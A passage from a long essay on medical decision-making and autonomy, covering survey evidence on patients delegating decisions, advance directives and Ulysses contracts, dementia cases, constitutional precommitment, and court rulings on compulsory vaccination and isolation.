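The word "decision" is also ambiguous. Kraetschmer, Irvine and Deber (1996), in *What Role Do Patients Wish to Play in Treatment Decision Making?*, distinguished problem solving, or finding the one right answer, from choosing the outcome one most wants. They surveyed 300 patients at a Toronto hospital who were having an angiogram, an X-ray of the blood vessels. The patients overwhelmingly left problem solving to their doctors, but many wanted to help choose the outcome. A patient who tells an interviewer that her doctor should decide may therefore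 mean only that he should do the problem solving.

Patients may also care about a part of treatment that the survey question leaves out. For example, a man may not mind which drug he gets but mind a lot about having to take it before breakfast. *The role of medication timing and patient involvement in adherence to treatment* reports a survey of 304 people with high blood pressure, of whom 60.2% preferred a passive role and only 12.8% wanted to decide by themselves. Yet 80.9% said that being able to fit their pills around their daily routine would encourage them to take part.

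### What healthy people expect to want

Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan (1992) compared 436 people newly diagnosed with cancer with 482 members of the public. In the public group, 64% thought they would want to choose their own treatment if they got cancer, but 59% of the patients wanted their doctors to choose.

Healthy people may therefore be bad at predicting how much control they would want if they were ill. But Degner and Sloan did not follow the same people from health into illness, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Association of Preferences for Participation in Decision-making With Care Satisfaction* (Ruhnke, Tak and Meltzer, 2020) used the General Social Survey's statement in a study of 13,902 hospital admissions in Chicago, and 71.1% of patients agreed with it, far more than in the national survey. This comparison has the same problem, because three-quarters of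 the patients were African American and about half rated their health as fair or poor. They also had four possible answers instead of six.

*Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a review of 44 studies, gives some support to the idea that illness affects how much patients want to decide, because patients with cancer preferred a passive role more often than other patients did. People also gave more passive answers to general questions than to questions about a particular treatment. A patient who has told her doctor in general terms that he should decide may still want a say in whether she has a mastectomy.

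Attitudes have probably changed since 1992 as well. *Patient preferences for shared decisions* (Chewning, Bylund and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 115 studies. In 50% of those published before 2000, and 71% of the later ones, most patients preferred to share decisions with their doctors. Some of this change may come from differences between the questionnaires, since Chewning and colleagues found that the choice of measure affected the answers.

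### Schneider on the duty to decide

The law professor Carl Schneider thinks bioethics has lost sight of patients like Ingelfinger. In *The Practice of Autonomy* (1999), he accepted that many patients want to make their own medical decisions, and that nearly all want doctors to treat them with dignity and concern. But he argued that most do not want the full burden of deciding. In the chapter *The Reluctant Patient*, he complained that bioethicists increasingly treated deciding as a patient's duty, even as evidence grew that many patients did not want to decide. His article *After Autonomy* (2006) calls this "mandatory autonomy".

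Defenders of mandatory autonomy can reply that patients who ask the doctor to decide are often frightened, or have learned to be deferential, and would later be glad to have chosen for themselves. *Decisional Conflict About Contralateral Prophylactic Mastectomy in Patients with Breast Cancer* examined the choice to have a healthy second breast removed as a precaution. About a quarter of the patients preferred a passive role. Among patients with a harmful BRCA gene variant, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer, those who preferred a passive role were more likely to feel torn about the decision. Their passivity may not have reflected a settled wish, but it is just as likely that patients who felt torn wanted somebody to decide for them, as Ingelfinger did, and making them choose would not obviously have helped.

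The historian David Rothman thought Schneider was attacking autonomy too soon. In *Revisionism Misplaced*, he recalled hearing European doctors object angrily to asking a woman to choose between having her whole breast removed and having only the lump removed. Where doctors think like that, patients who want to decide still need protection.

The surveys mostly support Rothman. In the review of 44 studies, only about 60% of patients on average had the role they wanted, and the others generally wanted more say. In *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference*, which covers people with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, the most common preference at the start of treatment was to decide together with the doctor (44.5%), but the most common experience was leaving everything to the doctor (33.2%). Once the disease was stable, however, 31.7% of doctors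 thought their patients preferred to make the final decision themselves after considering the doctor's opinion, while far more patients wanted to share the decision or leave it to the doctor.

Schneider is right that a doctor should not force a choice on a patient who has asked not to make it, but the evidence does not justify failing to offer the choice.

### O'Neill on trustworthy institutions

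The philosopher Onora O'Neill criticised consent procedures for a different reason. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), she argued that the procedures are meant to assure patients that nobody is deceiving or coercing them, and that talk of autonomy obscures this purpose. Fully specific consent is impossible, because any description of an operation leaves something out. She wanted patients to be able to control how much information they receive and to withdraw consent they have already given, and a longer consent form doesn't help them do either.

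O'Neill also thought that patients need trustworthy institutions, which consent procedures cannot replace. For example, a public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after open-heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England between 1991 and 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. A parent's signature on a consent form could not make the surgery safer. Regular checks on each unit's results, and the power to stop a failing one from operating, would have protected these children better.

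Even so, parents might have taken their babies elsewhere if Bristol had been honest about its death rates, so consent can support good institutions. Trust also cannot explain why the surgeon's secret cancer check was wrong, since nobody found out about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that whether a doctor needs permission to give a drug should not depend on whether a laboratory could trace it afterwards.

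### Deciding with a family and leaving it to the family

Some patients would leave the decision to their relatives instead of a doctor. Leslie Blackhall and colleagues (1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over at senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. They asked whether a patient should be told she has cancer that has spread, and whether she should decide about life support herself.

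| Group | Tell the patient about the cancer | Let the patient decide about life support |
|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 60% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 41% |
| Korean American | 47% | 28% |

In a survey now three decades old, many Korean American and Mexican American respondents thought the family should decide. Later generations may well think differently. Even at the time, a doctor who assumed that every Korean American patient wanted her family to make decisions about life support would have been wrong about more than a quarter of them, and a doctor who assumed that every European American patient wanted to decide for herself would have been wrong about a third. It would be safer to ask each patient, before any bad news arrives, how much she wants to hear and whom the doctor should talk to.

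Philosophers who defend *relational autonomy* hold that people form their values, and act on them, through relationships with others. On this view, a patient who talks everything over with her daughter is no less autonomous than one who decides alone. Brown points out that relatives often know what a patient cares about, can help her see what a treatment would mean for her life, and can speak up for her in a consultation. Brown also cites Gerald Dworkin's warning that if autonomy required complete independence, it would rule out loyalty and love.

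But a family-centred arrangement can go beyond helping a mother decide. The daughter might hear the diagnosis first and choose the treatment, perhaps without her mother ever knowing what is wrong. This can be a reasonable use of the mother's authority if she asked for it, but if nobody asked her, her family has taken the decision away from her. Doctors also need to speak to her alone, because relatives can pressure a patient, as T's mother did before T refused blood.

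### When giving up a choice is a choice

Brown thinks patients can rely on a doctor's knowledge without losing their autonomy. People who act on false beliefs are less able to get what they want, so believing a reliable expert helps them govern their own lives. A doctor's word is also evidence, which a patient can weigh like any other. A man who wants a vasectomy must know that it will make him infertile, but he doesn't need to understand the biology of sperm production.

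Letting a doctor choose is a further step, because his judgement then also replaces the patient's on which risks are worth taking.

The philosopher Mikhail Valdman defended this further step in *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010). He argued that making your own important decisions has no value in itself, so if someone else could reliably make them better by your own standards, you would lose nothing that matters in itself by letting them. Ingelfinger's relief fits this view. Many people would still feel that a life in which someone else chose their career, home and spouse was hardly their own, however well it went. But that worry is much weaker when a patient hands over one choice between two drugs, perhaps to save her energy for decisions she cares about more.

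Whether handing over a decision is a real exercise of autonomy depends partly on whether the patient can take the decision back. A woman with diabetes who lets a nurse adjust her insulin every week can end the arrangement whenever she likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of permission a "waiveable waiver", in which the patient tells the doctor to decide, or to spare her the details, until she says otherwise. This seems easy to reconcile with autonomy because she remains in charge of the arrangement.

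The scope of a patient's permission matters more when a decision is hard to reverse. A patient under anaesthetic cannot change her mind, so it is dangerous to tell a surgeon "do whatever you think best". She could instead let him remove any lymph nodes that look diseased but forbid him to remove the breast. Bioethicists usually dislike unlimited permission for this reason and encourage patients to consent to particular treatments as the need arises.

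The patient should also know something about the person who will decide. Brown warns that a patient who overrates her doctor will give his advice too much weight. Brown also discusses the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's point that experts' interests may differ from those of the people who rely on them. If a surgeon earns more by operating, for example, the patient needs to know that before she lets him choose between surgery and tablets. The surgeon needs to know about the patient too. If he has never asked a singer about her work, he should not choose between her voice and a better chance of survival.

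Patients seem to consider trust when deciding whether to delegate. In the Chicago study, patients least willing to leave decisions to doctors were about twice as likely to say later that they lacked confidence in their physicians (7.9%, against 3.9% of those most willing). Ruhnke and colleagues asked about delegation soon after admission, so poor care during that stay probably did not cause the reluctance, though earlier bad experiences might have. Even a patient with a realistic view of her doctor may find it hard to take a decision back because, as Brown says, going against medical advice takes unusual confidence. A doctor who agrees to decide should therefore check now and then that the patient still wants him to do so.

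### Rights a patient cannot give away

Beauchamp and Childress describe informed consent as a right, not a duty, and think patients should be able to waive it because its purpose is to serve autonomy. English law partly allows this. Under *Montgomery*, a doctor need not discuss the risks with a patient who has made clear that she does not want to hear about them.

But people cannot waive every right in medicine. Someone who joins a clinical trial may leave at any time, and she cannot waive that right even if she fully understands the waiver. Many legal systems also will not enforce a contract that requires a surrogate mother to hand over the baby after she changes her mind.

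One reason to stop people from giving up these rights, even if autonomy is what justifies them, is that a trial participant who could not leave would be under the researchers' arbitrary power, however freely she had joined. Mill similarly argued that a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his freedom. The rule also takes away less than it seems to, since a participant who wants to stay until the end of the trial can do so. The law only prevents researchers from keeping her there if she changes her mind.

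Letting people withdraw consent has drawbacks, because a binding promise is sometimes more valuable. Researchers may lose months of work when participants leave, and people who expect illness to distort their judgement may have good reasons to bind themselves in advance. But it is hard to see how an earlier signature could justify holding down a capable patient who has simply changed her mind about what happens to her body.

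### Representatives and the vote

Many citizens, like many patients, want someone else to make health care decisions. *Who wants to be involved in health care decisions?* found that 66% of people surveyed in England and 70% in Sweden wanted a health professional to decide about their treatment. Fewer, 33% in England and 55% in Sweden, wanted to be involved in local decisions about how to organise health and social care. A person in Sweden could therefore want a doctor to decide her treatment and still want a say in how local care is organised. Most of the earlier studies reviewed in *Participation preferences of health service users in health care decision‐making* found that members of the public wanted officials, experts or doctors to consult them on health policy, but did not want to make the final decision themselves.

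Voters hand over far more decisions to their representatives than most patients would to a doctor. A member of parliament decides on taxes, wars and hospitals for years, often including matters that did not come up at the election. In 1774 the politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that he owed them his own judgement and would not just follow their instructions. He then supported freer trade with Ireland and relief for Catholics, which many Bristol voters disliked, and in 1780 he withdrew from the election when it was clear he would lose his seat.

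Bristol's voters could remove Burke because they had given him power only for a limited time. A citizen may leave every political question to her representative, or stay at home on election day, but she may not sign away her right to vote in future elections. Like the right to leave a clinical trial, this limit protects her ability to change her mind and gives the people who decide for her a reason to keep listening.

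The ban on permanently transferring one's vote also protects other people. A patient who lets her doctor choose her tablets gives up control only over her own treatment. If citizens could sign away their votes, a party or an employer could collect thousands of them and use them to govern people who had never agreed to the transfer. Those people would have a complaint even if the citizens who signed never regretted it.

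## Advance directives and asking to be overridden

A patient who leaves a decision to her doctor can usually take it back later, but one who expects to lose the ability to decide has to make her choices in advance. She can refuse a specific treatment, such as a ventilator after a severe stroke. She can appoint a proxy to decide for her. Or she can sign a Ulysses contract, which asks her doctors to treat her in future even if she tells them not to.

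A Ulysses contract is a patient's advance request to have her later refusal of treatment overridden. The name comes from Homer. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Most advance refusals and proxies matter when a patient is unconscious or too confused to say what she wants, whereas a Ulysses contract applies when she is awake and telling her doctors no.

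### Refusing in advance

Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, anyone in England and Wales who is 18 or over and has capacity can make a binding "advance decision" to refuse treatment. They must specify the treatment, which they can do in everyday language, and they may limit the refusal to particular circumstances. If the refusal could lead to their death, they must also put it in writing, state that it applies even if their life is at risk, and sign it in front of a witness, who must sign too. The refusal then has the same force as one made with capacity at the time the question of treatment arises.

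A person who has refused a treatment in advance can withdraw the refusal at any time while she has capacity, just by saying so. It also becomes invalid if she later gives a proxy power over the same treatment, or does something "clearly inconsistent" with the refusal. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) illustrate this with a former Jehovah's Witness. Doctors need not follow the refusal if something has happened that she did not foresee and that would probably have changed her mind, such as the discovery of a cure. The refusal also does not apply while she can still decide for herself. This rule is sensible as long as somebody asks her what she wants, but nobody asked Rosa Pindo Mulla.

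Doctors will tend to treat when in doubt. The Act protects a doctor who gives treatment unless he is satisfied that a valid refusal exists, and it lets him keep a patient alive while a court decides. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Advance Decisions* (2026) warns that a court may override what look like clear and strongly held views because the patient missed a formality. For example, a woman who has told her family for years that she would never accept a ventilator has not made a binding refusal if she has never written it down.

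Advance decisions cover only refusals. A request *for* treatment is an "advance statement", which doctors should consider but need not follow, according to Mind's guide to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. The same limit applied to Leslie Burke, and it means nobody in England can write a fully binding Ulysses contract.

### A Ulysses contract from drafting to activation

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania. In a manic episode they may hardly sleep, feel invincible and spend money they do not have. Between episodes they can often decide as well as anyone else. Compulsory treatment usually requires a risk of serious harm, but Ruhr University Bochum (2023) points out that patients often do social and financial damage before they meet that threshold, and regret it afterwards.

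The Netherlands has had a law on Ulysses contracts, or "self-binding directives", since 2008, and revised it in 2020. A hypothetical Dutch teacher, Eva, has had three manic episodes. In the last one, she emptied her savings account and insulted her head teacher before anyone could lawfully admit her to hospital.

Eva writes her directive while she is well. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions. She must be at least 16, an independent doctor must confirm that she has capacity, and she must draft the document with the professional who treats her. It must describe when compulsory treatment should start, what it should be, how long it may last and when it must stop.

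Eva chooses two warning signs: sleeping less than four hours for three nights running, and stopping her lithium, which keeps her mood stable. If both appear, she wants doctors to admit her and give her an antipsychotic drug for up to three weeks, and to stop sooner if she is sleeping normally again. She asks her sister to watch for the signs. A psychologist described a similar real directive, under which a woman's doctors would admit and medicate her at once if she developed manic symptoms or cut down her medication.

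A year later the sister sees both signs and phones the clinic. The staff then have to agree with her, and they may not. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, a Dutch interview study by van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), one patient said that her own sister had once made such a call. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister had been right.

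Even if the staff agree, they still need a judge. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the usual route to compulsory care. An independent psychiatrist examines the patient, a care manager drafts a plan, the hospital's medical director checks it, and a public prosecutor takes the case to court. Scholten and colleagues say that authorisation can take more than four weeks, while mania can build in days. A mayor can order temporary care in an emergency, but Eva signed her directive to get help before an emergency arose. Van Melle and colleagues favour letting the psychiatrist and a trusted person apply together, with a judge hearing the patient and ruling within 24 hours.

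Suppose Eva tells the judge that she has been sleeping badly because of exam marking, that she knows the risks, and that she no longer wants the treatment. If she still has capacity, she will probably go home. According to Nauta and Meynen, Dutch law upholds a competent patient's objection unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others, and a threat to her savings meets neither condition. The directive therefore helps her mainly during a fairly narrow period, after she loses capacity but before the danger is serious enough for doctors to treat her without it. Setting an earlier trigger could prevent more damage, but it also makes it more likely that she will still have the capacity to decide when the trigger is met.

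Some theorists would enforce the directive anyway, since Eva knows how her episodes go and made her decision calmly. But she had capacity for both decisions, and her later refusal should win because it comes from the woman who would have to spend three weeks on a locked ward. Feinberg's soft paternalism would allow doctors to hold her briefly to find out whether she really has capacity, and a well-drafted directive gives them a good reason to check.

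Other countries offer less. In Germany advance directives are binding, but patients cannot set their own conditions for compulsory treatment. In England Eva could record a request for early admission, and the two doctors and the social worker who decide whether to detain her could treat it as evidence of what she wants.

### What patients think, and what happens in practice

In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed a survey sent to the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of 932 respondents with a bipolar diagnosis, 719 (77%) thought a "self-binding statement" was a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against it.

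Most respondents explained their answers, and the researchers could use 565 of the explanations. Of the 463 supporters who gave these, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. One, who had already given permission to be detained by staff, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date. Twenty-six thought that what people want when they are ill can still be valid, and 26 saw a threat to rights or self-respect. One opponent enjoyed mania, got important things done during it, and thought that depression did far more damage. More of the supporters than of the opponents had been through compulsory detention (36% against 25%), so ignorance of what it is like does not explain their support.

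The 77% figure needs some caution, though, because only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey. The question was whether others should respect a person's care plan "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". It did not mention force, and it would apply equally to a plan to stay out of hospital. Most of the written answers assumed that the ill person had lost capacity, so they lend little support to overriding someone who still has it.

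There is little evidence from practice because few Dutch patients have made a directive. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven who had, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Several said that directives brought treatment forward. A psychologist thought that delaying medication could double the length of one patient's stay, and the policy expert said that some patients accepted help voluntarily once they had a directive. But another patient had asked to be given medication as soon as she was admitted, and the ward did not learn of this for a week. The interviewees mostly liked the directives, as expected, since they were chosen because they had used them. Ordinary psychiatric directives reduce compulsory admissions, according to research that Scholten and colleagues cite, but nobody seems to have tested whether self-binding directives do too.

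### The contented patient with dementia

Eva will recover and can then judge whether her directive was a good idea, but people with advanced dementia will not recover. A medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman with Alzheimer's disease, whom he called Margo, as one of the happiest people he had known. She read mysteries, though her place in the book jumped from day to day, and she painted the same simple shapes over and over. Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo, while well, had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other illness once she had dementia. He asked what doctors should do if she now caught pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

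Dworkin answered that her autonomy requires them to let her die. He called the principle *precedent autonomy*, which holds that a capable person's decision about her later care stands until she changes it while still capable. He defended it with two versions of a case in which a Jehovah's Witness signs a refusal of blood and asks doctors to ignore any later plea for it. If the Witness loses his nerve and begs for blood while competent, Dworkin thought doctors should give it to him. They should not if an accident has deranged him and he will be appalled, once he recovers, that he was given blood. Regret alone does not explain the difference, because the competent man may later be just as appalled. Dworkin concluded that the competent plea counts because it is a new exercise of autonomy. A plea from someone deranged or seriously demented is not.

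The two cases show that future regret is not enough to justify refusing a plea, but they leave open whether it is necessary. The deranged Witness will recover his senses and have to live with what his doctors did, whereas Margo will never regret being given antibiotics. Dworkin admitted that many people would be outraged to see doctors refuse a patient who begs to live, and that there might be good reasons to treat her. He insisted only that treating her would violate her autonomy.

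In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued that such directives should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In a later talk, *Advance Care Planning*, she said one reason is that people are bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like, and she raised the possibility that directives discriminate against the later self. Dworkin could reply that Margo's interests include more than pleasure. She may have cared about the shape of her whole life and not wanted it to end in dementia, however cheerful she became.

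Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, takes a third position, arguing that some people with dementia can still value things, not merely enjoy them. A man who cannot remember what year it is may still think it important to be kind to the other residents. If so, his present wishes have some of the authority that Dworkin reserved for his past ones.

Whether doctors should follow Margo's directive depends heavily on why she signed it. If she wrote "no antibiotics" because she expected to be frightened and miserable, her prediction was wrong, and following the directive would not give her what she wanted. If she wrote that she wanted no treatment *even if she seemed happy*, she foresaw her current state, and Dworkin's argument is much stronger. English law allows for this distinction, because a refusal does not apply in circumstances that the patient did not anticipate and that would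 have changed her decision.

### Why directives often fail

Most people do not write anything so exact. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, reviewed the American evidence on living wills, which are directives about treatment near the end of life, and concluded that the policy of promoting them had failed. (Schneider is the critic of mandatory autonomy.) For a living will to work, people must write one, know what they will want, and say it clearly. The document must then reach the person making the decision, who must follow it.

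Only about 18% of Americans had a living will. Many people also changed their minds about life-sustaining treatment, some within two years. Their choices depended on wording too. In one study, 201 elderly people chose a treatment 12% of the time when the researchers described it negatively and 30% of the time when they described it positively, which fits what Halpern found about pre-ticked boxes. When Schneider asked people what their own living wills said, they typically answered that they didn't want to be "a vegetable", which gives a doctor little guidance when the patient has had a moderate stroke. Of 182 hospital patients who had completed a living will, only 16% had the form in their charts.

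Electronic records should have made living wills easier to find since 2004, but they can't make people better at predicting what treatment they will want. Fagerlin and Schneider recommend appointing a proxy instead, because a proxy will know the actual diagnosis and options. Research on surrogates shows that proxies guess wrong too, and in the one trial that tested it, reading the patient's living will did not make them more accurate. Patients who care most about one thing, as Jehovah's Witnesses do about refusing blood, still have good reason to write it down.

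People with bipolar disorder can look back on an episode and improve their directives, which nobody with dementia can do. Eva has looked back on each of her three manic episodes, and one Dutch patient said she improved her directive after every episode.

### Can a nation tie itself to the mast?

Political theorists use the story of Ulysses too. Elster notes in *Ulysses Unbound* that many of them see a constitution as a way for a people to protect itself from its own predictable mistakes. After a terrorist attack, for example, frightened voters may want to imprison suspects without trial. A constitution written in calmer times forbids it, and judges enforce the ban, as the crew kept Ulysses tied to the mast.

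As Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison between Ulysses and a people that binds itself with a constitution. He argues that Ulysses was one man who knew he was about to lose his reason, whereas the members of a people disagree even when they are all thinking clearly. If a majority today takes a different view of free speech from the majority that wrote the constitution, there is no reason to treat the older view as the people's real one. Ulysses also gave his crew exact orders, while judges have to work out what a phrase like "equal protection" requires. Waldron adds that a compulsory delay would be enough to handle a passing panic.

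Estlund points out that disagreement alone is not enough for Waldron's argument, because some objections are crazy or vicious. Waldron has to claim that people could *reasonably* reject any account of rights a constitution might contain.

Stephen Holmes defended constitutions on the ground that a people cannot decide anything until it has settled how to decide. Waldron answers that choosing a procedure is not like tying oneself to a mast, because it need not rule out any particular decision. Kis replies that Waldron accepts parliaments, even though his objections would also count against them, since their members are few and use their own judgement. Kis thinks a people may have good reason to commit itself to the procedure most likely to reach correct decisions, even if nobody is expected to go mad. This is a fair reply, but it relies on a claim about who decides better, which was Plato's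 starting point, instead of the comparison with Ulysses.

Elster came to distrust the analogy. He was struck by the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. The men who ratified the American constitution in the 1780s bound women and enslaved people who had no say in it, as well as everyone born since. Eva can rewrite her directive whenever she is well, but an American who wants to amend the constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Some constitutional limits have a better defence than self-binding. A rule against jailing the government's critics protects them from other people, and it would be justified even if the majority had never agreed to it.

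## When public health law compels treatment

Mill's harm principle protected C's decision to stop dialysis because her choice endangered no one else. But a man who refuses vaccination during a smallpox epidemic may catch the disease and infect his neighbours, so the principle lets society put pressure on him. How much pressure society may use depends partly on how much danger he creates.

### How one refusal endangers somebody else

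Epidemiologists use *R* for the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. For smallpox *R* is roughly 5. If 60% of people are immune, a patient who would have infected five others infects only two. If 80% are immune she infects one, and above that level outbreaks shrink and die out. In general she infects *R* × (1 − *s*) people, where *s* is the immune share of the population. This falls below one when *s* is greater than:

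1 − 1/*R*

This is the threshold for *herd immunity*, the protection that people without immunity get from the immunity of those around them. For measles, with an *R* of about 15, the threshold is about 93%. Newborn babies and some cancer patients can't have the measles vaccine, so they depend on other people being vaccinated.

The formula assumes people mix at random and immune people never catch the disease or pass it on. But unvaccinated children often live near one another. A state where 94% of children are immune to measles may have a school where only 70% are, and the first case there could infect four or five others. The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Record vaccine exemption rates fuel debate about school vaccination requirements* links higher exemption rates to a higher risk of outbreaks, particularly where unvaccinated children cluster.

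Someone who refuses a vaccine is usually right that her own decision makes almost no difference, because most unvaccinated people never start an outbreak. But ten thousand people can each be right about this and together bring measles back. The same reasoning applies to taxes, which people must pay even though the state would not miss any one person's money.

The case for compulsion is much weaker when a vaccine does little to stop transmission. If each patient would otherwise infect five others (*R* = 5) and the vaccine cuts transmission by only 30%, each would still infect 3.5 others even if everybody were vaccinated, so vaccination alone could not produce herd immunity. If such a vaccine mainly keeps people out of hospital, anyone who refuses it mainly endangers herself, and compelling her is largely paternalism. She might still take a bed that another patient needs, which is a serious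 argument for compulsion when the wards are full. At other times, the same argument would apply equally to risky sports such as skiing.

After the Omicron variant emerged, COVID-19 vaccines' protection against infection faded within months, while their protection against severe illness lasted longer. Austria made vaccination compulsory for adults in February 2022, with fines of up to €3,600. The government suspended the law a month later, before fining anyone, because it thought compulsion was disproportionate against Omicron.

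### Three refusals that reached the courts

In February 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's board of health ordered all inhabitants who had not been successfully vaccinated in the past five years to get a free vaccination. Henning Jacobson refused, saying that a childhood vaccination had caused him great suffering and that his son had reacted badly too. A court fined him five dollars.

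In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), U.S. Supreme Court Justice John Marshall Harlan upheld Jacobson's fine for refusing vaccination, reasoning that a community may defend itself against an epidemic. Jacobson had wanted to present evidence that vaccination was dangerous. Harlan answered that the legislature had to choose between rival medical theories and that a jury could not reopen its choice. He said judges could still strike down a health law that has "no real or substantial relation" to public health, and could step in when officials act arbitrarily. He also thought it would be cruel to vaccinate an adult whose condition made it dangerous, but Jacobson had not offered to prove that he had such a condition.

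Confining someone needs a stronger justification than fining them five dollars. The European Court of Human Rights' *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005) concerned Eie Enhorn, who learned in 1994 that he had HIV and had unknowingly infected a younger man. A county medical officer told him to inform his sexual partners, use condoms, limit his drinking and keep his appointments. After he missed five appointments, the officer asked a court to isolate him in a hospital. The court agreed, and judges kept the order in force for almost seven years. Enhorn repeatedly ran away, so he was confined for only about a year and a half.

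The Strasbourg judges set two conditions for detaining someone to stop an infection. The disease must be dangerous to public health, and detention must be the last resort, after the authorities have considered milder measures and found them insufficient. HIV met the first condition. But Sweden could not name any milder measure it had considered after the first order, and nothing suggested that Enhorn had infected anyone while he was on the run. The court held that Sweden had violated his right to liberty. Judge Jean-Paul Costa also asked why the authorities had made so little effort to find Enhorn if he was so dangerous.

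Czech law requires parents to have their children vaccinated against nine diseases. Pavel Vavřička refused the polio, hepatitis B and tetanus vaccines for his two teenagers, and officials made him pay about €110 in fines and costs. Other families' unvaccinated children lost or were denied preschool places. The European Court of Human Rights upheld both measures in *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), by sixteen votes to one according to its press release, *Court's first judgment on compulsory childhood vaccination* (2021).

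They appealed to "social solidarity", by which they meant that most people should accept a very small risk to protect those who are especially vulnerable. The Czech government put that risk at five or six cases of serious, potentially lifelong harm among about 100,000 children vaccinated each year. The moderate penalties also mattered. Officials could fine a parent only once, and unvaccinated children could still go to primary school.

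Vavřička objected that herd immunity can't justify requiring the tetanus vaccine, because tetanus does not pass from person to person. The judges replied that a state may require it to protect the children themselves. This is paternalism towards people too young to decide, and it has the same basis as the court orders that let doctors give blood to young Jehovah's Witnesses. That reasoning would not support a law requiring adults to be vaccinated against tetanus.

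### From a fine to a forced injection

Nobody treated Jacobson, Enhorn or Vavřička's children by force. Jacobson's lawyer told the Supreme Court that no American state vaccinated people forcibly. The Swedish government said it would not use coercion to treat HIV, and Czech law does not allow forced vaccination.

The upper rungs of the Nuffield Council's intervention ladder help to compare the alternatives. Disincentives are above defaults and incentives, followed by restrictions on choice and then measures that eliminate choice. A government needs a stronger justification for each step up. The measures in these cases fit the ladder roughly as follows.

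| Measure | Rung | What a person who refuses loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Disincentive | Money |
| Exclusion from school or work | Disincentive or restricted choice | A school place, or a job and its income |
| Isolation | No choice about where to go | Liberty |
| Forced injection | No choice about treatment | The final say over her own body |

The ladder leaves out how well each measure reduces the danger. A fine protects other children only if it changes a parent's mind, while keeping an unvaccinated child out of a classroom protects them at once. The Strasbourg judges therefore called the preschool rule protective rather than punitive. But a Czech parents' group, ROZALIO, pointed out that since preschool became compulsory at age five, unvaccinated five-year-olds have usually attended with younger children who must be vaccinated. That makes the rule look more like a penalty.

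The top of the ladder also includes two different kinds of compulsion, confinement and forced treatment. Enhorn lost eighteen months of freedom but nobody touched his body, while a forced injection would have taken seconds. Most people would probably choose the injection, yet governments that are willing to confine people are usually unwilling to hold them down and inject them. Bodily integrity seems to be the best explanation, both here and for the rule that a surgeon may not operate on a patient whose refusal rests on a simple mistake.

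### Who gives the order

In all three cases, medical experts estimated the risk, but the duty to obey came from the law. The Massachusetts legislature gave the Cambridge board its power to order vaccinations. Swedish courts ordered Enhorn's isolation. The Czech parliament created the duty to vaccinate, and the health ministry sets the details with advice from an expert commission.

*Authority and Expertise* (Viehoff 2016) explains how an expert's instructions can bind people. Suppose a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself but can tell you how. You ought to follow his orders because you already have a duty to help save the passenger, and obeying him is the best way to do that. His medical knowledge would not create this duty if you didn't already have it.

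Viehoff applies the same reasoning to a government's chief scientist. Suppose citizens have a democratically imposed duty to minimise the risk of spreading disease, and the best way to do so is to obey her. Her directives may then bind them, but only because of that duty. Viehoff does not count this as a core case of political authority, since governments claim to settle what people should do, all things considered. A chief scientist can say how many infections a school closure would prevent, but she has no special knowledge of how many months of schooling are worth losing to prevent them.

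Critics of emergency powers can reply that the scientist will weigh these things anyway. Almost any restriction reduces infection, so a law that requires her to do whatever is necessary leaves the trade-offs to her. The Cambridge board decided for itself when smallpox had become dangerous enough to require vaccination. Harlan defended this by saying that authority to decide in an emergency "must have been lodged somewhere". In Sweden, a county medical officer who could not safely wait could isolate a patient first and ask a court to approve it afterwards. Even the ordinary procedure gave Enhorn little protection. Swedish judges kept granting the officer's requests until December 2001, when they refused one because nobody knew where Enhorn was or how he was behaving.

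The objection holds for laws like these, but some delegations are tighter. In January 2022 the US Supreme Court blocked a federal agency's rule that would have required about 84 million workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests. The majority held that Congress had given the agency power over workplace hazards, not over public health in general, and did not deny that the virus was dangerous. On the same day, the court let another agency require vaccination for many health workers, because the law gave it wider power over patient safety. Delegation is safest when the law states a narrow aim, the power expires quickly, and someone other than the expert reviews each use of it.

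### Whether mandates raise uptake

Mandates have often been followed by more vaccinations. A footnote to Harlan's judgment quotes an encyclopedia on England's first compulsory vaccination law, passed in 1853. Public vaccinators vaccinated an average of 180,960 infants a year before the law and 408,825 in 1854. There was no comparison group, though, and some families may have switched from private doctors.

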